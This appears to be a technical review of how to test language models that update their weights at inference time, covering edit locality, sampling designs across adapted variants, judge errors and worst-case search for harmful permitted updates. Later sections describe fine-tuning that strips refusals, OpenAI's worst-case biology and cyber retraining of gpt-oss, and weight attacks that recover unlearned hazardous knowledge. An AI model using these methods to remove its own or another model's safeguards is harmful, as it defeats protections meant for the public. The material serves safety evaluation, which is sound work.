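Two updates commute if applying them in either order gives the same final weights. Adding two adapters prepared in advance is a simple case, because θ + Δ1 + Δ2 is the same sum in either order. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of updates of each type determines the final weights for every possible sequence if and only if all the update types commute.

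The order of gradient steps usually affects the final weights, because each step uses the gradient at the weights the previous step produced. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0. Example A pulls the weight toward 1, example B pulls it toward −1, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to its target. If A comes first, it moves the weight to 0.1, and B then moves it to −0.01. If B comes first, it moves the weight to −0.1, and A then moves it to 0.01. The weight ends up slightly closer to the target of whichever example came last.

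Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the general formula for two gradient steps of size η:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Here g_A is the gradient of the loss on A, and H_A is the Hessian, the matrix describing how this gradient changes as the weights change. In the one-weight example, both Hessians equal 1 and the gradients are −1 and 1, so the formula gives 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02, which matches the difference between −0.01 and 0.01. Because η is squared, halving the step size cuts the effect of order to about a quarter.

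The formula is accurate for single small steps. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports that, on several models, the measured gap was 99 to 100 percent of the predicted gap for learning rates up to 0.01. The formula is less reliable over longer runs. Sweeney used it to predict which of two orders would give the lower loss on a third dataset. In instruction tuning, the prediction was right 98.1 percent of the time after one step on each dataset, but 73.1 percent after 20. Testers therefore can't count on calculating the effect of order for a long sequence of updates, so the history has to list the updates in order.

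Ignoring the order of updates can also make another variable appear to have an effect when it has none. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, runs with different numbers of updates before a question also used different orders, so the number seemed to affect how much unrelated knowledge the model had lost by the end. When the researchers compared only runs with the same complete order, both runs in each of the 1,600 pairs ended with the same weights and had lost the same amount of unrelated knowledge.

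### Same count, different results

Zhao and colleagues compared the 24 schedules on the 760-million-weight model, using 6,000 tests in which the model had to retrieve one item from a long text. All 24 schedules made the same number of updates, but accuracy ranged from 19.7 percent for the worst to 34.2 percent for the best. The best schedule updated the earliest layers most often and the latest layers next most often, while the worst concentrated its updates in the middle layers. The researchers treat this as a result for one model and one task, not a general rule about where to update.

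They also compared updating just before a question with making the same updates just after it. On all four sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, updating first raised the log-probability of the target answer by 0.06 to 0.43 nats, which multiplies the answer's probability by 1.06 to 1.54. On Pythia-410M, another small model, the estimated gain was 0.16 nats, but the uncertainty range ran from −0.45 to 0.77, so the result was inconclusive.

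More updates did not reliably help. Across 18 LoRA settings, one update gave the best result in nine, two updates in seven, and four updates in two. Eight updates were never best. The researchers had predicted the best number of updates and were right in only seven settings.

### Acquisition, retention and locality

A high score immediately after an update can hide serious problems. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often judge test-time training by local proxy measures. Saka found that updating Qwen3-4B while it read improved one such measure, reducing next-token loss on books by 8 percent. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, the same model scored 84 percent with the whole document in view and 32 percent with only the last 2,048 tokens. When it first updated its weights on the whole document and then saw only those last tokens,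 it still scored just 31 percent. It had learned the document's style and vocabulary but not its facts.

The Control Map therefore uses three separate measures. Acquisition is whether the model learns the new information immediately, retention is whether it still has the information after later updates, and locality is whether its unrelated behaviour stays the same. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a locality test in which an edit changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tester then asks about someone else who works at the Illinois institute, and the answer should not have changed.

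Zhao and colleagues set a threshold for each measure:

- **Acquisition:** the new answer must become more probable.
- **Retention:** the new answer must still be more probable at the end than before the edits. At least 20 percent of the edits must also take hold, and at least half of those must last.
- **Locality:** success on unrelated questions may fall by no more than five percentage points.

If the uncertainty range crosses a threshold, the result counts as inconclusive. A system has to pass all three tests, so strong learning can't make up for damage elsewhere.

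The tests covered six LoRA settings on models with at most about 1.5 billion weights, using CounterFact, a collection of invented facts. All six settings passed acquisition, but none passed retention or locality. In one Pythia-410M setting, 81 percent of the edits took hold at first, but only about 1 percent of those survived the later updates. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, only 5 percent of the edits took hold at all. Success on unrelated questions fell by 31 to 53 percentage points across the six settings.

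ROME, which inserts a fact by calculating a change to one layer's weights, passed acquisition and retention at all 13 operating points (combinations of strength, number of edits and test set). It never passed locality, though some of the locality results were inconclusive rather than failures. In a grid of nine combinations, the damage ranged from 5.4 points at the lowest strength to 41.8 points at the highest.

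The thresholds are not impossibly strict. On GPT-2 XL, a related method called MEMIT passed all three tests on CounterFact with 2.1 points of damage, and AlphaEdit passed with 1.6 points at every number of edits tried. Neither result justifies using these methods elsewhere without new tests, as the comparison between MEMIT and ROME makes clear. This table gives the fall in success on unrelated questions, in percentage points, after four edits:

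| Model and benchmark | MEMIT | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 31.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiData-CounterFact | 69.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CounterFact | 8.0 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, zsRE | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WikiData-CounterFact | 70.5 | 70.5 |

MEMIT did less damage than ROME on one of the three benchmarks with GPT-2 XL and on two with Llama, where the third was a tie. On all three benchmarks, MEMIT taught the new facts more strongly to GPT-2 XL, while ROME taught them more strongly to Llama. The experiment can't identify the cause of these differences, because the editors' settings changed along with the model and the locality questions changed along with the benchmark. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) also reports that locality rankings differed across models and that a method's success at inserting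 facts did not predict its locality.

### Choosing the locality questions

If a model already gets a locality question wrong before an edit, marking its answer against the reference will hardly show what the edit changed. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of the zsRE questions that researchers use to measure locality, and before any edit its answers agreed with the reference answers on only about 33 percent of them. They recommend comparing the model's full output probabilities before and after the edit. Zhao and colleagues made such a comparison on GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, and MEMIT also did better than ROME there.

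The type of question used in testing also affects whether damage is found. When Saka wrote 30 facts into Qwen3-4B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose only from 71.5 to 72.2 percent. Its score on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 86.5 to 48.5 percent. About two-thirds of that drop came from answers that lacked the required marker and the rest from worse reasoning. A tester who used only MMLU would have found no damage. The size of the weight change was not a reliable sign of damage either. When Saka taught Qwen3-8B a rule using a different training objective, the weights changed by a larger proportion, but the GSM8K score moved by no more than 1.5 points.

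There is less evidence about dangerous behaviour. Zhao and colleagues tested models with up to about 3 billion weights on factual edits, recall and ordinary question answering. A safety evaluation could use the same three measures, but its locality questions would have to include harmful requests. Bakman and colleagues' fragile models stopped refusing harmful requests after one step on harmless examples, and questions about neighbouring facts could easily have missed that change.

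## Testing adapted variants across many inputs

A tester who has a full specification of the adaptation procedure can produce as many adapted variants as the budget allows. Each variant comes from a different adaptation context, such as another customer's contract or another set of worked examples, and may behave differently. The tester has to decide how many contexts to try, which ones, and how many questions to ask each variant.

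### Testing a model or testing a procedure

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) separates questions about a classifier, a fixed function that sorts examples into classes, from questions about a learning algorithm, which builds classifiers from data. A company that sells an instrument for identifying blood cells trains one classifier, builds it into the instrument, and needs to know how accurate that classifier is. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter must instead choose a learning algorithm, because the filter keeps learning from the messages each user flags. Testing one trained filter won't show how well the algorithm will work for thousands of customers.

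A developer who uses test-time training on a language model is in the same position as the email company. Dietterich lists four sources of random variation in tests of learning algorithms: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and wrongly labelled examples. A larger test set reduces the variation from the choice of test data, but it doesn't measure the effects of the training data or the algorithm's own randomness. To measure those, the tester has to run the learning algorithm several times and compare the results.

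Cross-validation, a common test of this kind, divides a dataset into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that for ordinary linear regression, the average error from this test is better understood as an estimate of the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same source, although people often take it as the error of their final model. Under their assumptions, once the inputs are fixed, the estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error, so a good result is no evidence that this particular model turned out well.

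An operator needs an average over many runs to judge a procedure that runs afresh for each query, but that average gives no assurance about any one user's variant. Its margin of error is also easy to get wrong. In one of Bates and colleagues' simulations, intervals designed to miss the true error 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time, because the same data was used for both training and testing and the errors were therefore correlated. A tester who builds hundreds of adaptation contexts by reshuffling a few documents could similarly underestimate the margin of error.

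### Contexts and probes

In a two-level design, the tester draws m adaptation contexts at random, runs the procedure once on each, and puts k probes (test questions) to each adapted variant. Suppose an unsafe answer scores 1 and a safe answer scores 0. We can split variant i's score on probe j into three parts:

Y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

Here μ is the average over all contexts and probes, a_i is the gap between variant i's own average and μ, and e_ij is whatever remains for that one answer. Let σ²(between) be the variance of a_i and σ²(within) the average variance of e_ij. Averaging one variant's k answers divides the variance of the e_ij part by k but leaves a_i untouched, because a_i is the same in every answer. The variance of one variant's average is therefore σ²(between) + σ²(within)/k. Averaging over m independent contexts divides this by m:

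Var(mean) = σ²(between)/m + σ²(within)/(mk)

More probes shrink only the second term. An evaluator could ask a single variant a million questions and know it very well, but still have little idea how the next variant will behave.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same split for ordinary benchmarks, where the two levels are questions and repeated answers to each question. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking more times can cut it by at most two-thirds.

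A common error is to treat all mk answers as independent. Miller found the same problem on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage. The usual formula gave a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.44 points, but the correct figure was 1.34. If every variant gets the same number of probes, the tester can avoid this problem by averaging each variant's scores and treating the m averages as the data. A mixed-effects model estimates the two variances separately, which helps in choosing m and k for the next round. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the mixed-effects model agrees with Miller's formula when answers are equally correlated within every group.

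The variance formula assumes fresh probes for each variant. If all variants get the same k probes, an unlucky choice of probes affects every variant alike, which adds a variance term that shrinks only as k grows. But shared probes make comparisons with a control more precise, because the variants and the control get the same hard and easy questions.

The test design also has to match the way the service adapts. If the service trains on a document and keeps the variant for a whole session, the tester can run many probes on that variant. If it trains on the entire prompt, including the question, a new question produces a new variant. The tester then has to insert each probe into the prompt and run the procedure again, so k probes per context require k adaptation runs.

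In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured a related split in fully trained models. They compared 150 models with about a billion weights each, built from 25 collections of training data, with three pretraining runs per collection and two separate safety-training runs per pretraining run. They measured how often each model failed to refuse prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The data collection accounted for 49 percent of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32 percent, and the random seed of the safety training for 19 percent. These estimates are rough (the range for the data collection runs from 12 to 70 percent), but the seed had an effect even though it changed only the order of the safety-training examples.

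Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect in fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. After four passes through the same data with the same settings, Llama-3.2-1B complied with either 73 or 82 percent of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Some of that spread came from randomness in generating the answers. A tester should draw a new seed for every run, as the deployed service would, because fixing one seed would hide variation that users will encounter.

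### A failure in one context out of a hundred

Suppose that 1 percent of contexts produce a variant that answers unsafely on half its probes, while all other variants do so on 0.1 percent. The mean is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599

or about 0.6 percent. The variance between variants is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.499², about 0.00247, and the variance within them is about 0.00349. With a budget of 10,000 answers, the tester could divide them in several ways:

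| Contexts | Probes per variant | Standard error of the mean | Chance of including an affected variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.97 points | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.57 points | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 points | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.17 points | over 99.9% |

A test of one context has a 99 percent chance of missing the problem and giving a rate of about 0.1 percent. Otherwise it gives a rate of about 50 percent, which is even further from the true mean.

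If 1 percent of contexts produce an affected variant, the chance that m contexts include at least one is 1 − 0.99^m, which reaches 95 percent at about 300 contexts. In general, a 95 percent chance of finding a problem that affects a share p of contexts requires testing about 3/p contexts, so a problem in one context out of 1,000 requires about 3,000.

Even with 100 contexts, there is a 37 percent chance that the sample includes no affected variants, and the results then look more precise than they are. The tester would see about ten unsafe answers in 10,000, spread evenly over variants that all seem alike, and would calculate a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.16 percent, far below the true mean of 0.6 percent. The variance formula is still correct, but the tester has to estimate σ²(between) from a sample that contains none of the variants that make it large. To avoid misleading readers,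 the tester could add that finding no affected variants in 100 contexts is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a problem in up to 3 percent of variants.

The mean also doesn't show how the unsafe answers are distributed across variants. It would be the same if every variant were unsafe on 0.6 percent of probes. But in this example, a service that handles a million contexts a day would create 10,000 variants a day that are unsafe half the time. An engineer would then look for what the contexts that produce these variants have in common, instead of trying to improve safety everywhere.

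Testers should therefore report both the mean and the share of variants that exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 5 percent unsafe answers, that share is 1 percent in the example, but it would be zero if the failures were spread evenly. Testers should set the threshold before seeing any results, because otherwise they could easily pick one that no variant exceeds.

The threshold also determines how many probes each variant needs. With ten probes, a rule that flags any variant with two or more unsafe answers would catch about 99 percent of variants that fail half the time and wrongly flag about one healthy variant in 22,000. If a variant fails on only 5 percent of probes, it takes about 60 probes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one unsafe answer. A tester could screen every variant with 60 probes, then run several hundred more on any that gave an unsafe answer.

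### Choosing the contexts

These probabilities describe the real service only if the contexts are a random sample of those the service will handle. Evaluators would normally draw them from logs of real use, or from a pilot if the service hasn't launched. Many queries may come from one customer or draw on one document, so 300 queries from five customers provide much less information than 300 queries from 300 customers.

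Random sampling can miss rare domains. If medical records make up 0.5 percent of a service's traffic, a random sample of 300 contexts has a 22 percent chance of including no medical records. The tester can instead draw a set number of contexts from each domain and weight each domain's result by its share of traffic when calculating the overall mean. Results can depend on the domain. Bakman and colleagues' fragile 3B model became unsafe after one step on everyday instructions but not after an equal step on mathematics problems.

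Hostile inputs need a separate result because attackers decide how common they are, so past traffic doesn't show how often to expect them. Antonelli and colleagues found that test-time training weakened safeguards much more when an adversary influenced the training data. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found that this form of training left harmfulness largely unchanged with ordinary mathematics problems, but could amplify a model's existing behaviour, safe or harmful, when the data contained harmful requests. A fixed set of hostile contexts tests how the learning procedure handles known problems. Finding the worst permitted context requires a separate, deliberate search.

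### Capability that a base-model test misses

Adaptation can also make a model more capable than its base score suggests. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time, with 50 rounds of reinforcement learning and 512 attempts per round. One problem was to write fast code for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. Without updates, the best of 25,600 attempts ran in 5,390 microseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip, about four times as long as the best human entry's 1,371. With updates, the model produced code that ran in 1,161 microseconds. An evaluator who tested only the base model, even with thousands of attempts, would have rated it far below the human experts whom the adapted model beat. On a different coding problem, however, the adapted model did not significantly outperform the best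 human.

Gains are smaller in other kinds of work. The method by Ouyang and colleagues raised scores on the long-text test RULER by 2.9 to 4.1 points on four models. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a system with only 48 million weights for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The system solved 35.8 percent of 120 public tasks with 50 steps of adapter training and 28.3 percent without, a difference of nine tasks.

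### Controls

A gain or loss after adaptation can have causes other than the update. The tester needs at least three controls: the same system with no update, an update on neutral data, and the training data placed in the prompt while the weights stay fixed.

The version without updates should get the same computing budget as the adapted variants, as in the comparison with 25,600 attempts. It should also get the same probes, so that the tester can subtract the scores question by question. In one of Miller's examples, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

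Updates on neutral data separate the effect of the content from the effect of training itself. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in two instruction collections and then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than when they trained it on the collections' original answers to the same questions. Most of the harm therefore came from the new content, and little came from the training process. If a neutral update had been just as harmful, the learning rate or the choice of layers would have been a more likely cause.

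Putting the data in the prompt without training on it shows whether the model needed to change its weights. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) tested a model on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model scored 40.9 percent with no examples, 50.5 percent with ten examples in the prompt, and 57.8 percent when it also trained on them. Showing the model the examples accounted for 9.6 points of the 16.9-point gain, so comparing only the first and last scores would overstate the effect of training.

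Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, provide a similar comparison on five mathematics contests from 2025 and 2026. Their method trains a model on its own solutions and revisions, without correct answers. They also tested a version that keeps the weights fixed and lets the model solve each problem again with its previous solution in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

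| Model | Base | Updated weights | Previous solution in prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8 | 42.0 | 39.7 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 61.9 | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 72.2 |

On the two larger models, updating the weights helped less than using the prompt, although the prompt version used more computation on each answer. The two together added 13.9 points on average, so testing either one alone would have missed more than half of the gain. Updating the weights with CANON, another training method in the comparison, lowered the average score of each of the three models by 1.4 to 2.0 points.

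Wu and colleagues adapted each model separately to each of five contests, so in the two-level design each model has only five adaptation contexts, however many questions the contests contain. For the 8B model, the gains from updating the weights were 3.9, 2.8, 6.7, 4.3 and 2.8 points, with a mean of 4.1 and a standard error of 0.7. The gain is clearly positive on contests like these, but five contexts are too few to estimate how often such an update goes badly wrong.

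In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the prompt control to Yuksekgonul and colleagues' system. They kept its search method, which builds new attempts on earlier ones, but replaced the weight updates with written notes about what had worked. They also ran the search with neither updates nor notes. The table combines results from both papers for gpt-oss-120b on three mathematical problems, in which the model writes programs that construct functions to prove bounds:

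| Setting | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| Search, fixed weights | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| Search with weight updates | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| Search with notes | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

On the second autocorrelation problem, the search alone achieved 78 percent of the improvement that the version with weight updates made over independent attempts. On the Erdős problem, the search alone did slightly worse than independent attempts. Notes beat weight updates on all three problems, and Liu and colleagues measured a reduction in computation of 83 to 85 percent. Each score in the table is the best one found, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

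These results also matter for safety, because an operator who can get the same capability from notes doesn't need to change the weights that testers examined. But the notes may change the model's behaviour, so the system still needs testing with them in place.

### When adaptation misleads the judge

A test with thousands of answers usually relies on another language model to judge which ones are harmful. A variant trained on a single prompt can overfit and produce gibberish, endless repetition or an echo of its input. These replies don't help anyone do anything dangerous, but the judge may mark one as harmful if it opens by agreeing to the request.

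Antonelli and colleagues measured this error with 300 replies that people had already labelled, on which their judge was 91.0 percent accurate. They added 50 degenerate replies from their own adapted models, and the judge marked all 50 as harmful. They then tried several ways of checking whether a reply was valid before accepting a verdict of harm:

| Validity check | Accuracy on all 350 replies | Degenerate replies marked harmful |
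|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 50 |
| Fixed rules for repetition, echoes and similar faults | 90.9% | 5 |
| Language model | 88.0% | 0 |
| Language model, allowing for replies cut short | 92.3% | 0 |

The rules missed five replies that looked well organised but still had unfilled blanks. The first language-model check caught every degenerate reply, but it also rejected some harmful replies as incomplete because the benchmark cuts replies off at 150 tokens. This more dangerous mistake raised the number of harmful replies that passed as safe from 6 to 26. Telling the checking model about the cut-off removed the problem. The final accuracy of 92.3 percent is higher than the original 91.0 percent only because all 50 added replies were now judged correctly. The judge still made the same 27 errors on the original 300 replies.

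The problem also arises in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter or word, and the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these replies as unsafe. For one model, measured harmfulness rose as its replies became less coherent. The researchers conclude that the judge had scored a lack of capability as a lack of safety. Even among models that still wrote full replies, measures of harmfulness and refusal gave conflicting results.

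Researchers also differ in how they count invalid replies. Suppose a variant gives 100 replies, of which 8 are harmful and 20 are gibberish that the judge marks as harmful. Without a validity check, the harmful rate is 28 percent. Antonelli and colleagues count invalid replies as safe, which gives 8 percent. Chang and colleagues leave them out, which gives 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. The tester should report the invalid share separately, because readers can't tell from any of these rates that a fifth of the replies were useless. People should also label a sample of the adapted variants' replies, because the judge may be less accurate on them than on the base model's replies.

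### The cost of testing many variants

Each adapted variant needs its own run of the test suite, so testing 300 variants on 500 questions produces 150,000 answers, compared with 500 for a single snapshot. The neutral-update and prompt controls could each add another 150,000. Chang and colleagues' study of 150 models required about 9.6 million answers to its jailbreak prompts alone.

If one adaptation run costs c_a and one probe costs c_p, the total is m(c_a + k·c_p). For a fixed budget, the number of probes per variant that gives the most precise mean is

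k = √[(c_a/c_p) × (σ²(within)/σ²(between))]

In the worked example, the ratio of the variances is about 1.4. If one adaptation run uses as much of the budget as 100 probes, the best choice is about 12 probes per variant, with the rest of the budget going to more contexts. The tester may still want more probes per variant to detect variants that fail less often.

A single gradient step on a prompt takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times. At the other extreme, Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate that one of their training runs costs about $500, so adapting a model to 300 contexts would cost $150,000 before any testing. Ten contexts would cost $5,000, but even if all ten variants behaved well, the tester could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that no more than 26 percent of contexts would produce a bad one.

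## Searching for the worst adaptation the procedure allows

Random sampling shows how a service usually behaves, but a tester has to search deliberately to find the permitted update that does the most harm.

### The worst-case objective

Let P be the set of permitted updates: all the data, settings and orderings that the deployed procedure can accept. Let H be a harm measure, such as the share of harmful requests that a variant answers. The tester looks for the highest value of

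H(T(θ, D; λ)) over all (D, λ) in P

To look for a dangerous capability, the tester replaces H with a score on tasks that require it.

This is a nested optimisation. In the inner search, the adaptation procedure changes the weights to lower its own training loss, which is unrelated to H. In the outer search, the tester changes the data and settings to raise H. Each update the tester tries requires a full adaptation run and enough probes to score the resulting variant, whereas an ordinary search for harmful prompts keeps the model fixed and needs only one answer per prompt.

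An evaluator cannot try every possible update. For example, a procedure that trains on five documents from a collection of 10,000 can choose about 8 × 10¹⁷ different sets of five. Antonelli and colleagues describe the worst case for test-time training as a two-level search but leave the full search to future work.

### Search methods and their cost

A grid search picks a few values for each setting and tries every combination, so the number of runs grows quickly as settings are added. The search space in *TamperBench*, the toolkit for testing models after updates, has six training lengths, two learning-rate schedules, three prompt formats and four adapter sizes, which make 144 combinations. The learning rate can take any value in a thousandfold range, and trying just seven values would bring the grid to 1,008 runs for one model and one dataset.

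Random search has a 95 percent chance of trying at least one of the worst 5 percent of combinations within 59 runs, however large the space is. But the worst combination may be far more harmful than the rest of that 5 percent.

Guided search uses the results so far to choose the next run. *TamperBench* used a Bayesian optimiser, which fits a statistical model to earlier scores and proposes settings that look promising. It allowed 40 runs for each combination of model and kind of fine-tuning, or 6,720 training runs across 21 models and eight kinds. Each kind used one fixed dataset, so the search covered the settings but not the data.

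Guided search works well when similar updates have similar effects. Zhao and colleagues found some of this regularity across their 24 update schedules. They fitted a simple model in which each group of layers adds or subtracts a fixed amount of accuracy, depending on how often it updates. When they predicted each schedule's accuracy from the other 23, the typical error was 1.6 percentage points, while the best and worst schedules were 14.5 points apart. Such predictions could guide a search toward bad schedules, but not reliably to the worst one. Harmful behaviour may be less regular. With Bakman and colleagues' fragile 3B model, results from mathematics problems alone would have given an optimiser little indication that everyday instructions could lead to harmful behaviour.

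Differentiation avoids some of this trial and error by calculating how a small change in the data or settings would change the final score. Take the one-weight model from the discussion of update order, which starts at 0 and covers a tenth of the remaining distance to its target c at each step. After ten steps the weight is

(1 − 0.9¹⁰)c ≈ 0.65c

The tester therefore knows, without another run, that raising c by 1 would raise the final weight by 0.65. For a language model, software can compute the same kind of derivative by working back through every gradient step. It has to store or recompute the model's state at each step, so the method suits procedures with only a few steps. Words can't change by small amounts, so the tester also has to turn the calculated direction into real text and run the procedure on it to see whether the score rises.

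| Method | Adaptation runs | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Product of the numbers of values (1,008 in the example) | Values between the grid points |
| Random search | 59 for a 95% chance of reaching the worst 5% | Rare extremes |
| Guided search | 40 per model and kind of fine-tuning in *TamperBench* | Regions that early runs made look safe |
| Differentiation | One per correction, each costing several ordinary runs; 100 for 20 corrections from each of 5 starting points | Effects that appear only after many steps |

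Developers can use the same nested structure for defence. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that its safeguards survive real ones. The researchers tested it on 26 fine-tuning attacks and specified separate sets for training and testing. A tester should keep this separation, because a model may resist only the attacks used in its training.

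### What a search result proves

If a search finds a permitted update that makes the model dangerous, the procedure can produce a dangerous model, however many other variants are safe. The tester still has to confirm the score, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high by chance. Suppose 40 variants each answer 5 percent of harmful requests, and the tester scores each on 100 probes. There is a 68 percent chance that at least one will score 10 percent or more. The tester should therefore run the worst update again with fresh probes and report the second score.

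The variant must also still work, because a badly damaged model may be of little use to an attacker. *TamperBench* measures harm with StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they are. The researchers accepted an update only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the "most harmful" version of Qwen3-8B had dropped from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro. The optimiser maximised only the harm score, and the researchers applied the limit afterwards, so some of the 40 runs may have produced models that they then had to reject.

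If a search finds no bad update within its budget, that doesn't show that none exists, and only a proof can cover every permitted update. A random search still allows an estimate of how common bad updates are, as in the earlier sampling tests, but a guided search doesn't, because its runs aren't a random sample.

The effect of enlarging a search depends on what the tester adds to it. In one set of *TamperBench* experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the worst of 70 runs reached a StrongREJECT score of about 0.63. Adding two more optimisers to the search made no difference, but using 47 times as much training data raised the worst score to about 0.7. Results also depend on who does the searching. *TamperBench* cites a review which observed that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training steps, while tests by other researchers found that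 the best defences withstand several hundred.

A negative result therefore means little unless the tester reports the conditions of the search:

- **Starting point:** the exact base weights, any adapter or earlier updates already in place, and whether the model still refused harmful requests at the start.
- **Permitted data:** who can supply the data, how much, what filters apply, and which datasets the search actually tried.
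- **Budget:** the number of adaptation runs, the steps in each, the probes per variant, the tools available to the model, and the total computing cost.

The tester should also publish the score of every run. If the worst score was still rising in the last few runs, a longer search would probably have found something worse.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

OpenAI carried out a large search of this kind before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, so how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts is weak evidence of what determined attackers could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training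 software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

Because this attacker can use any data, the two levels of the search almost merge. The researchers could train directly for the capability that worried them, which left little searching to do outside the training itself. A tester of a restricted procedure can't do this, because the permitted data may never include examples that teach the capability.

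The researchers mainly used additional reinforcement learning. One stage nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe prompts while preserving general ability. For biology, they added specialist data and trained the model to use a web browser. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model exceeded the experts' baseline of about 20 percent. The retrained model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk, scored higher than the retrained model on three of four internal tests and one point lower on the fourth. The two performed about equally on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation.

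Cybersecurity training achieved less. The researchers used 264 challenges from hacking contests and kept the professional-level ones for testing. The retrained model improved on those by an amount within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other ways of drawing out the capability added at most four percentage points. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for training to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

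OpenAI was testing its own product, and these findings contributed to its decision to release the model. The researchers give several reasons why they may have fallen short of the true maximum: their training data was small and had gaps, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, so the comparison understates what those could do.

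### Weight changes as a guide to unforeseen failures

Fine-tuning tests can also help predict failures that need no fine-tuning. Che and colleagues studied 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, nearly all of which they had trained to suppress hazardous biological knowledge, using eight methods. They tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of change to the weights or internal activations. The table shows the best version from each of four of the methods. It gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25 percent. The last column is a conversation score that measures general ability before any attack.

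| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best weight or activation change | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

With representation rerouting, the prompt attacks recovered almost nothing, so a tester who used only prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Every fine-tuning run took 16 steps or fewer, and for six of the eight methods a single step restored more than 25 percentage points. Many test-time procedures take that many steps. TAR held up best, but the model it protected had trouble with basic fluency.

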